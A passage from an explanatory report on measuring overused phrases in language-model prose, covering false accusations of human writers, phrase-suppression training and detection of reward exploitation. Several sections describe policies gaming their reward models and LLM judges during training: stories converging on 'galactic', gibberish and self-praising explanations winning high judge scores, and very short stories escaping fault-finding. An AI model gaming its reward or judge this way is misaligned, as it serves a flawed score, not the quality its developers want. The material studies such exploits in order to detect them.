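| 3,000 | 9 | 54% | 0.4% |
| 10,000 | 19 | 99% | 0.7% |

Even a false-positive rate of 8% may be too high. If a teacher checks 1,000 essays of 3,000 words each and models wrote 100 of them, a threshold of six flags about 88 machine essays and 76 human ones, so almost half of the accused students would be innocent. With 300-word essays and a threshold of one, four in five of the accused students would be innocent.

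The calculation assumes that hits are independent, but real hits cluster because writers repeat themselves. If hits always came in pairs and the average rates stayed the same, a threshold of six at 3,000 words would catch 83% of machine texts and wrongly flag 19% of human ones, more than twice the false-positive rate with independent hits.

Writers also differ in their habits, and using a longer text does not correct for this. Suppose half of human authors produce 0.2 hits per 1,000 words and the other half 1.8, so the average is still 1. At 3,000 words, the metric would flag 45% of the second group and almost nobody in the first. At 10,000 words and a threshold of 19, it would still flag 44% of the second group. A longer text allows an author's wording to be measured more precisely, but some people may naturally use wording that resembles a model's.

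In a large set of texts from a known model, as in a study of a training run, the author isn't in question and differences between individual texts largely average out. Neither is true of a single text by an unknown author.

### People who are easy to accuse

The best-known false accusations concern people writing in a second language. *GPT detectors are biased against non-native English writers* (2023) tested seven detectors on essays for the TOEFL, an English test for foreign students, and on essays by American 13- and 14-year-olds. *Computational Approaches to Understanding Large Language Model Impact on Writing* (2025), a thesis by one of the researchers, reports that the detectors wrongly flagged an average of 61% of the 91 TOEFL essays. All but two of those essays were flagged by at least one detector. The detectors made almost no mistakes on the American essays.

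The suggested reason is limited word choice. The TOEFL essays that all seven detectors flagged had especially low perplexity, meaning a language model could easily predict their words. The detectors flagged fewer of the TOEFL essays after the researchers had ChatGPT enrich the vocabulary, and more of the American essays after they had it simplify the vocabulary. *Amplifying, Not Learning* (2026) argues that even detectors trained on examples of human and machine text largely measure how typical a text is.

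This result does not carry over directly to slop metrics. A learner with a small vocabulary is unlikely to write "tapestry" or "intricate", so a list of such words might flag fewer learners than native speakers. The risk is greater for advanced writers who have memorised formal phrases for essays, or whose editors add them. Park, Jeong and Kim (2026), in *Style as a Confound*, compared 135,389 manuscripts by non-native writers before and after professional editing. The edits raised the scores of some detectors and lowered those of others. Across 13 detectors, the share of human texts wrongly flagged ranged from 0% to 100%, so whether detection is fair to these writers depends on the detector.

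The evidence since 2023 is mixed. *Same Origin, Different Verdicts* (2026) cites a test by Stowe and others in which sixteen systems still labeled essays by learners of English as machine-written more often. But the best commercial detectors now make few mistakes on older human texts. *AI-written admissions essays are widespread but penalized* (2026) reports very low error rates for GPTZero and Pangram on essays applicants submitted before ChatGPT existed. GPTZero's rate rose about tenfold when the researchers accepted less confident results and counted "mixed" results as machine-written. Desai and colleagues found that, of 9,687 English documents written by people, Pangram 4.1 mislabeled none as machine-written and Google's Gemini 4 Carbon mislabeled one.

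Formal writing carries a similar risk, because its fixed register and template make human texts resemble both one another and machine text. *Large Language Models and Forensic Linguistics* (2025) cites a study in which detection software misclassified up to about 8% of human manuscripts for some types of medical journal. By contrast, *Why AI Detection Fails for Academic Integrity* (2026) reports that GPTZero and Pangram flagged at most 1.3% of its original texts from 2013 to 2015. A phrase counter could do worse than either detector on formal writing, since it would count every "crucial" and "additionally", which are common there.

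Reference corpora such as Project Gutenberg contain few recent novels, which is a clear reason to expect this to happen to genre novelists, though there is little direct evidence of how often it does. A thriller writer who relies on the genre's stock phrases could easily be in the group with 1.8 hits per 1,000 words.

Readers can make the same mistake without a metric. In the study by Russell and colleagues, the inexperienced readers treated any unusual word, and often a neutral tone, as a sign of machine writing. *SlopBench* cites work by Miklian and Katsos showing that the features that separate machine from human text do not necessarily predict which human texts readers will accuse of being machine-written. In May 2026, a writer in contention for the Commonwealth Short Story Prize was accused of using AI. According to Desai and colleagues, the magazine Granta, which had published the story,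 asked Claude whether AI had written it and was widely mocked for doing so. The accusation did not stand, and the story won the overall prize.

Whole-text detectors seem to work fairly well on fiction. When Desai and colleagues tested models on 200 stories newer than the models' training data, accuracy was at most 3.4% lower than on older fiction. A novelist accused of using a chatbot because of a phrase count can also point to a similar rate of those phrases in any books she published before chatbots spread.

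## Whether the scores reveal a model exploiting its judge in training

Researchers who study a training run have thousands of texts from a known model, but they still have to explain why the wording changed. If stock phrases become more common during training, the reward model may be scoring text higher for containing them, or the policy may have picked them up for another reason. So it matters whether preference training rewards such phrases at all.

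### Human feedback and overused words

Juzek and Ward (2025), in *Word Overuse and Alignment in Large Language Models*, compared two versions of Llama 3.2, a small open model from Meta. The base version was trained only to continue text. The Instruct version had further training, including on pairs of answers in which people had preferred one. Juzek and Ward gave both versions the first halves of 9,853 PubMed abstracts from 2020, and each version wrote more than two million words of continuations.

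"Underscore" occurred 4.3 times per million words in the base version's output and 124.9 times in the Instruct version's. "Nuanced" had the largest relative increase, from 0.6 to 51.4, although the lower figure is based on only about one occurrence. The later training made 814 words significantly more common, and 813 of these were also significantly more common in the Instruct output than in the abstracts' real, human-written second halves.

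This comparison can't show that human preferences were the cause, because the Instruct version had also been trained to follow instructions and avoid unsafe answers. Juzek and Ward therefore tested the preference directly. They had the Instruct version write hundreds of versions of the same abstracts, and removed those with notorious words such as "delve". They then chose 30 pairs of about equal length from the rest, each with one version containing many of the words that Instruct used especially often and one containing few. They recruited 400 people in African and Asian countries where English is widely used, because technology companies often hire feedback workers there. After excluding careless participants, they had 4,039 ratings, 52.4% of which favoured the version with more of these words.

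The evidence does not support the paper's claim that this preference is highly significant. The main test treats the ratings as independent, although each person rated up to 20 pairs and each pair received about 135 ratings. A second analysis accounts for this, but its reported test compares the share with zero instead of 50%. The reported figures imply a standard error of about 1.6 percentage points, so 52.4% is only 1.5 standard errors above an even split, a gap that chance could easily produce.

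Participants seemed to dislike "nuanced", even though it was the word with the largest increase. They chose the version with more of the favoured words 54.5% of the time when it did not contain "nuanced", but only 46.6% when it did. Juzek and Ward suggest that the word may have stood out, as "delve" does. Raters who had not yet read much chatbot prose may have reacted differently.

If the preference is real, its small size would not prevent it from having a large effect. Under the Bradley-Terry model, a preference of 52.4% corresponds to a score gap of about 0.1. Training usually includes a penalty that keeps the policy close to its starting version. With such a penalty, the ideal policy follows the rule

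new probability of a text ∝ old probability × e^(score / β),

where β is the strength of the penalty. At a β of 0.1, a gap of 0.1 makes the higher-scoring text about 2.7 times as likely as before, relative to the other. At 0.02, the factor is about 150. A preference too slight for any single rater to notice could therefore turn into an obvious habit.

### Superficial features that reward models overweight

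A reward model can also exaggerate what people like. Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025), in *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, tested this for five features: length, list formatting, jargon, flattery of the user, and vagueness. They had a language model rewrite an answer to strengthen one feature, then rewrite the result to remove that feature. They compared the two rewrites because rewriting may itself change an answer's score.

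For each feature, they made 100 such pairs. Three people judged each pair, as did four reward models and three language-model judges (GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 3.7 Sonnet). Across the five features, the models disagreed with the human majority in 39.4% of cases. For jargon and vagueness, the reward models disagreed with people more than half the time, which is worse than chance.

A strong preference does not prove a bias, because people may share it. The reward models chose the version with lists 89.5% of the time, but people liked lists too, and the models disagreed with them in only about 15% of cases. The language-model judges, however, favored flattery more than people did, choosing the flattering version about 75% to 85% of the time, while people chose it about half the time.

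All four reward models learned from the same collection of preferences. In a sample of 2,500 pairs from it, people chose the answer with jargon 54.4% of the time when only one answer contained any. The imbalance is slight, and jargon may have been more common in answers that were better for other reasons. In the rewritten pairs, where little else differed, the five features had an average correlation of −0.12 with people's choices and +0.36 with those of a strong reward model. The reward model had apparently learned to reward features that accompanied good answers without making them better.

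Bharadwaj and colleagues used questions rather than story prompts, and none of their features is a stock phrase, though jargon and vagueness come closest. Together with the Llama comparison, their results make it plausible that reward models score some wording too highly, but they don't show that any particular phrase becomes common in stories for this reason.

### Two hundred steps with one reward model

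Baldo and colleagues followed such a process through a full training run for fiction. They trained Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, an open model released after preference training or something similar. The model wrote short stories for 12,414 prompts from LitBench, a collection of story prompts and human preferences between stories. A reward model trained on those preferences scored each story.

To estimate writing quality independently, they ran saved versions of the policy through EQ-Bench Creative Writing, a separate test from EQ-Bench's slop score. The policy writes 96 stories, a language model scores them on 22 criteria, and the test combines those scores into a result from 0 to 100.

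When the reward model was the only source of reward, its score kept rising for all 200 steps, but the benchmark result peaked at 58.9 and fell to 54.8 by the end. The stories also converged on one theme. At the end of the run, almost every story written for 971 prompts outside the training data contained the word "galactic", whatever the prompt asked for.

The habit also appeared in the reasoning that the policy writes before each story, which the reward model never scored. The share of these passages that named r/WritingPrompts, the Reddit forum the prompts came from, rose from 1% at the start of training to 59% by the end. Counting words only in the finished stories would have missed this change.

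### Penalties written during training

Baldo and colleagues' remedy, called Dynalize, adds penalties to the reward while training continues:

1. Every five steps, a large language model, GLM 5.2, receives 32 recent rollouts with their reward-model scores and labels that show which ones scored above their group's average.
2. It looks for a flaw that recurs in the high-scoring rollouts and describes it in a sentence or two. It has to find the flaw in answers to at least two prompts.
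3. A second check discards any description that overlaps with an existing penalty. At most one new penalty joins the list each time.
4. A smaller model, acting as judge, checks every new rollout against the whole list.
5. A penalty leaves the list once the rollouts no longer trigger it.

The reward for a story y written for prompt x is then

r(x, y) = reward-model score − λ × Σ h_j(x, y),

where h_j is 1 if the judge finds flaw j in the story and 0 if it does not, and λ is 0.5. A story that scores 12 and triggers four penalties gets a reward of 10. A story that scores 11 and triggers one gets 10.5, so the update favours it despite its lower score.

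GLM 5.2 wrote 15 different penalties for fiction. At step 10, it wrote a penalty for dialogue that sounds profound but contradicts itself or goes in circles. Later penalties covered stories that ran far too long, characters who lecture like philosophers, and villains who give up their beliefs after one short speech. None of the 15 includes the word "galactic", although a penalty from step 40 covers stakes that escalate to a cosmic scale.

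| Reward during training | Peak benchmark result | Result at step 200 | Average reward-model score, steps 150–200 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward model only | 58.9 | 54.8 | 12.19 |
| Reward model and penalties | 62.1 | 60.5 | 10.93 |

The reward-model scores differ by 1.26 points. For two stories with these scores, the Bradley-Terry formula predicts that people would prefer the one from the run without penalties 78% of the time. The benchmark instead ranks the policy trained with penalties higher.

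However, GLM 5.2 both wrote the penalties and scored the benchmark. If it is biased against particular features of prose, it could have written penalties for them and then given higher scores to stories without them. In a parallel experiment on counselling, Baldo and colleagues had two other models rescore the same conversations, and all three rated the policy with penalties higher. They did not repeat this check for fiction, and no human readers compared the stories. The decline from 58.9 to 54.8 is less open to this objection because that run used no penalties.

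A language-model judge can also give high scores to writing that has collapsed. When Jia and colleagues trained a policy with an ordinary reward model, its responses degenerated into largely unreadable gibberish. The policy still received 8.87 on WritingBench, a public writing test judged by a language model, which was the highest score in their comparison. A separate reward model that closely followed human judgments gave it 2.83, against 3.84 for their own method. The spread of "galactic" is useful evidence for Baldo and colleagues partly because they can count the word without a judge.

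They also tried to repair the reward model, but only for counselling. They added about 15,000 preference pairs in which the rejected reply showed one of the behaviours they had discovered, and retrained the reward model. A new policy still raised its reward score while its benchmark score fell, and most of its flaws were different from the earlier ones. A list of exploits from one run may therefore be of little use in the next, even on the same task.

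### What a phrase count would catch

Baldo and colleagues report no slop scores, so we can only infer from the exploits what the scores would have shown. A fixed list of stock phrases would probably miss "galactic", because it is an ordinary word in science fiction and nobody compiling a list before the run would have had a reason to include it.

Recalculating word frequencies during training would easily expose the exploit. The best reference corpus is the policy's own output before training, because it already contains the phrases that the policy overused from the start. Suppose 1% of the first version's stories for the 971 test prompts contain "galactic", and 5% of a later version's do. The count would rise from about 10 stories to about 49, or roughly five standard errors. Chance would rarely produce such a rise, even if the program checked 20,000 words. The actual share of stories containing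 "galactic" eventually reached almost 100%.

Both versions need to answer the same prompts, but even then a word can become more common because the text has improved. In the Llama comparison, "radar" was 27 times as common in the Instruct version's output, because several of the abstracts were about radar and only the Instruct version kept to the subject. A frequency table still lists "radar" alongside overused words such as "underscore".

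Phrase counts can detect only some ornate prose. In *POLARIS*, Rajendhran, Russell and colleagues (2026) trained a small Qwen model to write long stories, with Gemini 3 Flash as the judge. Their rubric adds points for six qualities, such as a distinctive voice and vivid scenes, and subtracts them for ten faults. They added overwrought language to the faults after seeing models produce purple prose when optimising for the positive qualities. A fixed list would find some of this prose, since lists made from model fiction contain words such as "shimmered", but it would miss a novel metaphor that was excessive.

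Other exploits leave the vocabulary almost unchanged. Jia and colleagues measured how much of each response was needless explanation or praise of the response itself. Responses from the policy trained with an ordinary reward model had an average length of 1,872, of which 417 (22%) was such text. Responses from Writing-Zero, the policy they trained with a judge that compares two responses, averaged 1,292, of which 58 (4%) was such text. The additional explanation and praise accounted for more than 60% of the difference in length.

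Recalculating phrase frequencies might reveal such explanations if they always used the same wording, such as "this story perfectly captures". Otherwise, only their length and position would reveal them. They could even improve a slop score measured per 1,000 words, because their plain sentences would dilute the stock phrases in the story.

Rajendhran and colleagues found that very short stories could also receive inflated scores, because the judge had fewer sentences in which to find faults. They therefore multiply the reward by the square root of the ratio of the story's length to the requested length, with a minimum factor of 0.15, so a story a quarter of the requested length keeps half its reward. A phrase count would not detect this exploit, since the sentences in a short story may be normal.

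| Exploit | Fixed list of stock phrases | Frequencies recalculated during training | Another simple check |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Galactic" in almost every story | misses it | finds it | none needed |
| Purple prose | finds some | finds some | share of adjectives |
| Explanations that praise the story | misses them | finds them only if the wording repeats | length of text after the story ends |
| Padding or very short stories | misses them | misses them | length compared with the request |
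| Gibberish | misses it | probably misses it | share of words missing from a dictionary |
| Pseudo-profound dialogue | misses it | misses it | none; it takes a reader or a judge |

Gibberish would probably get an excellent slop score, because random strings contain no stock phrases. Recalculating the frequencies could also miss it if each string occurred only once. The dialogue is even harder to detect because it can consist entirely of common words, as in one of GLM 5.2's examples, where one character says "I want to die" and another replies "You are dead".

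### When slop is not a sign of exploitation

A metric can also raise a false alarm, most simply when the slop was there before the training run began. Baldo and colleagues' policy had already gone through a full round of training at its developer. Some of the repetition in model prose comes from even earlier, such as the sentence templates that OLMo learned from its pretraining text. A high slop score at step 200 is therefore evidence about the reward model only if the score at step 0 was lower.

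A slop score can rise during training even if the model isn't exploiting its judge. The update makes everything in a high-reward rollout more likely, including parts that had no influence on the reward. If the four best stories in a group of 16 happen to contain "took a deep breath", the phrase will become more common although it did not raise their rewards. The policy may also have learned to write more dialogue, which increases its use of "muttered" and "said".

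Wang and colleagues found that the association between a feature and success affects how soon a model starts to exploit a judge's bias towards that feature. They planted known biases in a judge by adding a bonus to its score for answers that contained a certain feature, and measured how often the feature occurred in successful and unsuccessful answers early in training. In one task, the model started to exploit a bonus for particular words at about step 116 and a bonus for self-praise at about step 478. The odds of finding the favoured words were slightly higher in successful answers than in unsuccessful ones (an odds ratio of 1.09), while the odds of finding self-praise were about half as high in successful answers as in unsuccessful ones (0.53). They suggest that ordinary progress on the task helped spread the words before the bonus took over. In such a case, the early rise in a feature's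 frequency is not exploitation, even if the later rise is.

Another possibility is that readers like the phrase. If people slightly prefer abstracts that contain "underscore", a reward model that scores those abstracts slightly higher is predicting their choices correctly. The word becomes a problem only when the policy puts it in every abstract, and a reward model that scores each text separately cannot detect that repetition. The result is slop, but calling it judge exploitation would stretch the term, because the score for each text was correct.

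The rewriting method of Bharadwaj and colleagues could help separate these cases. A researcher could take several hundred rollouts that contain a phrase, replace the phrase with a plain alternative, and score both versions. If the scores do not change, the phrase probably spread along with something else. If they fall and readers see no difference in quality, the reward model is scoring the phrase too highly. That would be direct evidence of a bias, and a rise in the phrase's frequency would then show that the policy had begun to exploit it.

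### No measured precision or recall

None of the studies discussed here reports precision or recall, the usual measures of a detector, for a slop metric. Precision would be the share of the metric's alarms that coincide with a real exploit, and recall would be the share of real exploits that set off an alarm. The table of exploits above is also untested, since it was inferred from what each method counts.

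The 15 penalties for fiction allow a very rough guess at recall. Three are for flaws that could leave clear traces in word frequencies: cosmic stakes, a line from the prompt repeated as a refrain, and mock documents inserted into the story. Three more are for excessive length or garbled text, which other simple programs could detect. The remaining nine are for problems with plot, logic or speech, such as a surprise twist that clears the hero of guilt. By this count, word frequencies would catch a fifth of the flaws. But a language model wrote the list, and its instructions gave length and formulaic openings as typical examples, so the list is not a fair sample of exploits. It also can't be used to estimate precision.

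The planted biases of Wang and colleagues come closer to a proper test, because they make it possible to tell when exploitation begins. The reward during training was

reward = ordinary judge's score + 0.5 × bonus,

where the bonus is 1 if the answer has the planted feature and 0 otherwise. The ordinary score was available separately throughout, so Wang and colleagues could date an exploit from the widening gap between the two scores and the spread of the feature. They trained Qwen3-4B in eight settings, and exploitation appeared in six.

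They then gave several detectors the prompts, answers and rewards, but not the separate scores. The best was a language-model agent that compared early and late answers and could run its own calculations. It found the exploit in all six runs and dated its start to within 20 steps on average. Two simpler monitors that examined each step in isolation missed three of the six. This supports comparing a policy with its earlier self, as recalculating frequencies does. But none of the detectors was a slop metric, and because all six runs contained an exploit, the test could not measure how often a detector would raise a false alarm.

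Results on outside benchmarks were mixed in the same experiment. After training with a bonus for self-praise, the policy scored 23.7 on a test of instruction-following, compared with 33.3 after training without a planted bias. On Arena-Hard, where a language model compares answers, it scored higher with the bonus (10.5) than without it (8.5). Wang and colleagues suspect that the exploit happened to match that judge's preferences.

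Natural exploits are harder to label, since nobody has planted them. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) has two judges grade the same answers every 20 steps, the one used in training and a stronger one from a different model family. It records the share of rubric criteria that the training judge marks as satisfied but the stronger judge rejects. If researchers recorded slop scores at the same steps, they could check whether the scores rise along with this share or rise earlier and give an early warning. The labels would still be imperfect, because the stronger judge's grades are only a better estimate of quality and can share some of the training judge's biases.

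### Predicting an exploit before training

A slop metric may have another use before training starts. Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026), in *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, studied judges that compare a policy's answer to a mathematics problem with the correct one. Some of these judges accept worthless answers, such as a lone opening brace or the words "Thought process:". Lyu and colleagues argue that a policy will first exploit the pattern that earns the most undeserved rewards at the start, which they call its exposure:

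exposure = responses per step × share with the pattern × share of those the judge accepts.

Suppose the policy writes 256 responses per step. One pattern occurs in 2% of them and the judge accepts it 60% of the time, so it is rewarded about 3.1 times per step. Another occurs in 0.5% and the judge accepts it 90% of the time, so it is rewarded about 1.2 times. The formula predicts that the policy will exploit the more frequent pattern first, even though the judge is more likely to accept the other when it occurs.

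To test this, Lyu and colleagues added 14 such patterns at different rates to the examples used to train a small policy before reinforcement learning. Across 36 runs with seven judges, the policy exploited a pattern in 12. The first pattern it exploited had the highest exposure in all 12, but the highest acceptance rate in only six. In six further runs with two planted patterns, predictions recorded before training were all correct. Doubling exposure roughly halved the number of steps before exploitation began.

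The prediction covers only the first exploit. In several runs, the policy later switched to a pattern that the judge accepted more often. The final version may therefore have a different exploit from the first, which is a reason to examine versions from throughout the run.

For fiction, a slop fingerprint of the starting policy would show how often each phrase occurs. The extra score that the reward model gives for the phrase would have to replace the acceptance rate in the calculation, and the rewriting test could estimate that score. Multiplying frequency by extra score would then give 0.015 for a phrase that is in 30% of stories and earns 0.05 extra points, and 0.005 for one that is in 1% of stories and earns 0.5 extra points, so the first phrase should spread first.

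This extension is untested, and fiction differs from the experiment in important ways. Lyu and colleagues used a policy with 1.5 billion parameters and problems with a single correct answer. They had to plant the patterns because only 19 of 174,760 ordinary responses contained any of them. Many models, by contrast, already repeat stock phrases often, so if a reward model scored one too highly, training would have plenty of examples to reinforce from the first step.

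## Training a model to avoid what the metric counts

A developer who can count a model's overused phrases can also try to stop the model from writing them. Paech and colleagues built two tools for this. The Antislop sampler blocks listed patterns as the model writes, and Final Token Preference Optimization (FTPO) retrains the model so that it seldom begins to write them.

Simpler methods work badly. The usual way to ban a word is to forbid its first token, which may be the whole word or only a piece of it. If "catatonic" consists of the tokens "cat" and "atonic", banning it also blocks every other word that starts with the token "cat". When Paech and colleagues banned 8,000 patterns this way, the quality score of Gemma-3-12b's writing fell from 67.8 to 28 out of 100. Telling the model to avoid certain words is also unreliable, because naming a word in the prompt can make the model more likely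 to use it.

### The Antislop sampler

At each step, a language model gives every possible next token a probability, and a program called a sampler picks one at random according to those probabilities. The Antislop sampler can also undo its choices:

1. The model writes as usual, while the sampler records the tokens and the probabilities at each position.
2. The sampler checks whether the text now contains a listed word, phrase or sentence pattern.
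3. If it does, the sampler goes back to the position where the pattern began.
4. It lowers the probability of the token that began the pattern.
5. It picks again, and the model continues from the new token.

The new probability in step 4 is

p_new = p_old × 10^(−10s),

where s is the strength of the ban, from 0 to 1. At 0 nothing changes. At 1 the sampler divides the probability by ten billion, which amounts to a complete ban. Values in between give a soft ban, which lets a word through when the model has no good alternative.

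The sampler filters alternatives with a rule called min-p. If min-p is 0.1, a token stays available only if its probability is at least a tenth of the most likely token's. This prevents the sampler from replacing a banned word with nonsense.

Paech and colleagues give the example of a user who asks for an essay on tapestry weaving while "tapestry" is on the list, with s at 0.2 and min-p at 0.1. The model writes "The art of Tapestry", and the sampler goes back. "Tapestry" had a probability of 0.99 at that position, and the next most likely token, "Mural", had 0.0005. The ban lowers "Tapestry" to 0.99 × 10^(−2), or 0.0099. "Mural" has about a twentieth of that, so min-p excludes it and the sampler picks "Tapestry" again. The sampler then ignores the match at this position to avoid going back forever.

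The same ban has a different effect after the words "a rich" in a story. Suppose the model gives "tapestry" a probability of 0.30 and "mixture" 0.20. The ban lowers "tapestry" to 0.003, which is less than a tenth of the probability of "mixture", so min-p rules it out and the story continues with "mixture" or another word.

At a strength of 0.4, the sampler removed about 90% of the listed patterns from ordinary stories, but still allowed a listed phrase when the prompt required the model to use it three times. At full strength it removed all the listed patterns, and the quality score was slightly higher than without the sampler. It also removed every "not X, but Y" construction from the output of Qwen3-4b, a small model that used the construction often.

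The sampler's main drawback is that it is slow, because it may have to go back hundreds of times in one text. A list of 1,000 patterns slowed writing by 69%, and a list of 8,000 slowed it by 96%, so a text took about 25 times as long with the longer list. Paech and colleagues call these worst-case figures, since most users would need much shorter lists.

### Final Token Preference Optimization

A retrained model can write at full speed. Whenever the sampler goes back, it has found a position where the model was about to use an overused pattern, and it also has the model's own alternatives for that position. FTPO turns this into a training example with three parts:

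- the prompt and the story so far, such as "Once upon a time, Princess"
- the rejected token, here "Elara"
- several chosen tokens, here "Madelyne", "Nadia", "Freya" and "Isolde"

The method works on logits, the raw scores that a model converts into probabilities. A token whose logit is 2 points higher than another's is e², or about 7.4, times as likely. For each chosen token, FTPO calculates the gap

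Δ = logit of the chosen token − logit of the rejected token

and a loss, a number that training tries to reduce:

loss = ln(1 + e^(m − Δ)).

Here m is the margin by which the chosen token should win, 2 by default. FTPO takes a weighted average over the chosen tokens, with the weight (m − Δ)/m limited to between 0 and 1.

Suppose "Elara" has a logit of 8 at some point in training, and three of the chosen names have 5, 9 and 10.5.

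| Chosen token | Logit | Gap to "Elara" | Loss | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Freya | 5 | −3 | 5.01 | 1 |
| Nadia | 9 | 1 | 1.31 | 0.5 |
| Isolde | 10.5 | 2.5 | 0.47 | 0 |

Training mostly raises "Freya" relative to "Elara" and raises "Nadia" by a smaller amount. "Isolde" is already ahead of "Elara" by more than the margin, so it no longer affects the update.

Two further terms keep the model close to its original state. One covers the chosen and rejected tokens, whose logits can move by up to 0.5 at no cost, after which the cost grows with the square of the excess. The other covers the rest of the vocabulary, where any movement has a cost that grows with its square. In the settings for a list of 2,000 patterns, the total is

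total loss = preference loss + 0.05 × cost for chosen and rejected tokens + 0.4 × cost for all other tokens.

Moving the logits of all the chosen and rejected tokens by 4 would add 0.05 × 3.5², or about 0.6, to the loss. Moving all the other logits by 4 would add 0.4 × 4², or 6.4. The model can therefore learn to avoid "Elara" with a fairly small penalty, while changing the rest of its vocabulary incurs a large one.

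### Why ordinary preference training does more damage

The usual method, Direct Preference Optimization (DPO), trains on pairs of outputs, one chosen and one rejected. It widens the gap between their probabilities relative to the original model. A wider gap always lowers the loss, so training keeps widening it even after the chosen output has become the more likely one. Overused phrases are among those the model favors most strongly, so making them less likely takes large changes, and DPO has no separate term to limit changes to the probabilities of the rest of the vocabulary.

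Paech and colleagues trained Gemma-3-12b with both methods on the same examples. The suppression rate in the table is the percentage drop in how often the listed patterns appeared.

| Version of Gemma-3-12b | Patterns on the list | Suppression rate | Writing quality | Long stories |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | none | 0% | 67.8 | 51.3 |
| FTPO | 2,000 | 92.4% | 68.9 | 47.5 |
| FTPO | 4,000 | 90.2% | 67.3 | 49.4 |
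| FTPO | 8,000 | 83.4% | 67.5 | 52.3 |
| DPO | 2,000 | 82.0% | 63.0 | 36.6 |
| DPO | 4,000 | 80.6% | 58.2 | 34.8 |
| DPO | 8,000 | 81.4% | 54.6 | 26.9 |

FTPO removed more of the patterns than DPO and kept writing quality within about a point of the original. DPO suppressed about 81% of the patterns regardless of the list's length, and its quality score fell by 5 to 13 points. The gap was widest in long stories, where small faults such as repetition can accumulate.

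FTPO outperforms DPO, but the table may overstate the gap. Both methods trained the model until it preferred the chosen token in 85% of examples, but in a separate test with 1,000 patterns, DPO began to damage the writing at around 40%. A developer could limit the damage by stopping DPO earlier or raising a setting called β, but either would weaken suppression. With β raised from 0.1 to 1, DPO lost less than 1% in quality but suppressed only 74.7% of the patterns, compared with 94.4% for FTPO on the same data.

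FTPO may also harm the model's performance somewhat. The version trained on 2,000 patterns scored 3.8 points lower than the original on long stories, and its accuracy on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, fell from 59.0% to 55.9%. The version trained on 8,000 patterns did not score lower than the original on either test. A longer list is unlikely to do less harm, so some of these differences are probably chance variation between training runs.

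Results for other models varied. With a list of 1,000 patterns, FTPO suppressed 89% in Mistral Small, whose quality score rose from 72.9 to 74.6. It suppressed only 66% in Llama-3.3-70B. The Llama model easily became repetitive during preference training, so Paech and colleagues trained only its final layer.

GPT-5 gave the quality scores and Claude Sonnet 4 scored the long stories. No humans rated any of this writing. Five of GPT-5's six criteria concern specific faults (spelling and grammar, formatting errors, incoherence, inconsistent tense or perspective, and repetition), and the sixth covers overall quality. A steady score is therefore good evidence that the training did not break the model, but weak evidence about whether people would enjoy the stories more.

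### A low score from a broken model

Paech and colleagues also switched off parts of FTPO to see what each contributed. With the default settings, the suppression rate was 84.5% and the quality score was 67.9. When they effectively removed the margin, so that training kept pushing after the chosen tokens were already ahead of the rejected ones, suppression rose to 98.2%, but quality fell to 19.6 and the model began to repeat single words. Removing the term that restrains the chosen and rejected tokens gave 94.5% suppression and a quality score of 39.7.

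A developer who looked only at the slop metric would have picked the version that repeated single words. This case is extreme, but a low score means less after any training on the list. If a model was not trained on the list and rarely writes "shimmered", it probably also avoids many overused phrases that nobody has listed. Training on the list can remove the listed phrases without reducing the others. Similarly, scientific authors dropped "delve" while their estimated use of chatbots kept rising.

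### New favourites after a ban

When a sampler blocks a phrase, the model usually replaces it with its next most likely choice. If the sampler rejects "shimmered", the replacement may well be "glimmered", which has the same tone and may not be on the list. Paech and colleagues cite a benchmark in which models got around word bans by slightly changing a word's spelling or using a closely related form.

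The best evidence on substitution concerns characters' names, which are easy to count and to replace. Mozo Quesada, Gálvez Rojas and López Valverde (2026), in *Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction*, had 20 models and model variants write 44,782 stories in four languages. Each story had to include the same five pictured or listed items in a fixed order. To measure repetition without a list of suspect names, they calculated the probability that two randomly chosen characters share a name:

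Slop Ratio = Σ c(c − 1) / (N(N − 1)),

where c is the number of characters with a given name, N is the number of named characters, and the sum runs over all names. If 20 of 100 characters are called Elara and the other 80 all have different names, the ratio is (20 × 19)/(100 × 99), or 0.038. If a ban then turns every Elara into a Hemlock, the ratio is still 0.038, although a count of Elaras has dropped to zero.

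Mozo Quesada and colleagues split the ratio into two parts to show such replacements. The known part comes from names that made up at least 2% of a model's characters before any intervention, and the emergent part from all other names. They then told each model not to use its 20 most frequent names. They also tested their own method, in which the model writes a story with placeholders and proposes five sets of names. A program rejects any set containing a name that is already too frequent in the model's earlier stories or in the current run, then picks the remaining set to which the model assigns the highest probability.

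| Measure | No intervention | Ban on 20 names | Names checked against a running count |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slop Ratio, known names | 0.0703 | 0.0021 | 0.0000 |
| Slop Ratio, emergent names | 0.002 | 0.0142 | 0.0036 |
| Share of characters with the most common name | 20.9% | 7.9% | 2.6% |
| Characters in English stories whose name is in US records | 52.2% | 20.2% | 43.7% |

The ban almost eliminated the known part and raised the emergent part about sevenfold, but the two together fell by more than three quarters. Gemma 3 27B's most frequent name was Tiber before the ban, with 68 characters in about 200 stories, and Hemlock under it, with 44. The model did overuse new names, but on average they were much less dominant than the old ones. Mozo Quesada and colleagues conclude that a ban merely moves the repetition to other names, which understates how much the ban reduced it.

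The ban also made the names stranger. In English stories, the share of characters with a first name found in US records fell from about half to a fifth, as models invented names such as Zorvath and Thalric. A count of the 20 banned names would have shown only the improvement. The ban backfired for Llama 3.3 70B, which had rarely named its characters before. The model called 78 characters Zorvath and 73 Zephyrine, and its Slop Ratio rose from 0.028 to 0.081. A vaguer instruction to avoid clichéd names made no significant difference across the models.

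In a rare independent check of FTPO, Mozo Quesada and colleagues also tested a version of Gemma 3 27B trained with the method. Its Slop Ratio was 0.044, about half the original's 0.091. Elara, the original's second most common name, was no longer in the top three, but Tiber was still first, given to 47 characters. Tiber was common only in Gemma's English stories for this task, so a list made from Reddit prompts may never have included it. When the researchers then banned 20 more names, the overall ratio fell to 0.025, but Fitzwilliam became the most common name, given to 51 characters, more than Tiber had been before the ban.

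Paech and colleagues expected some replacement of this kind. After listing a model's overused patterns, their program has the model write again with those patterns banned, recalculates the frequencies, and can add any newly overused patterns to the list. In the published settings for the list of 2,000 patterns, however, the number of additions after the first round is zero. The 92.4% suppression rate for that list therefore measures how well the model avoided the patterns it originally overused and doesn't count any new ones.

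In the tree of slop fingerprints, the retrained Gemma-3-12b came closest to the human authors. This is some evidence that FTPO did more than replace one set of overused patterns with another, because the researchers made a new fingerprint for the retrained model, which would have included any new patterns it overused to the same degree. The tree is not an independent test, though, because training removed the patterns that had determined the original Gemma's position.

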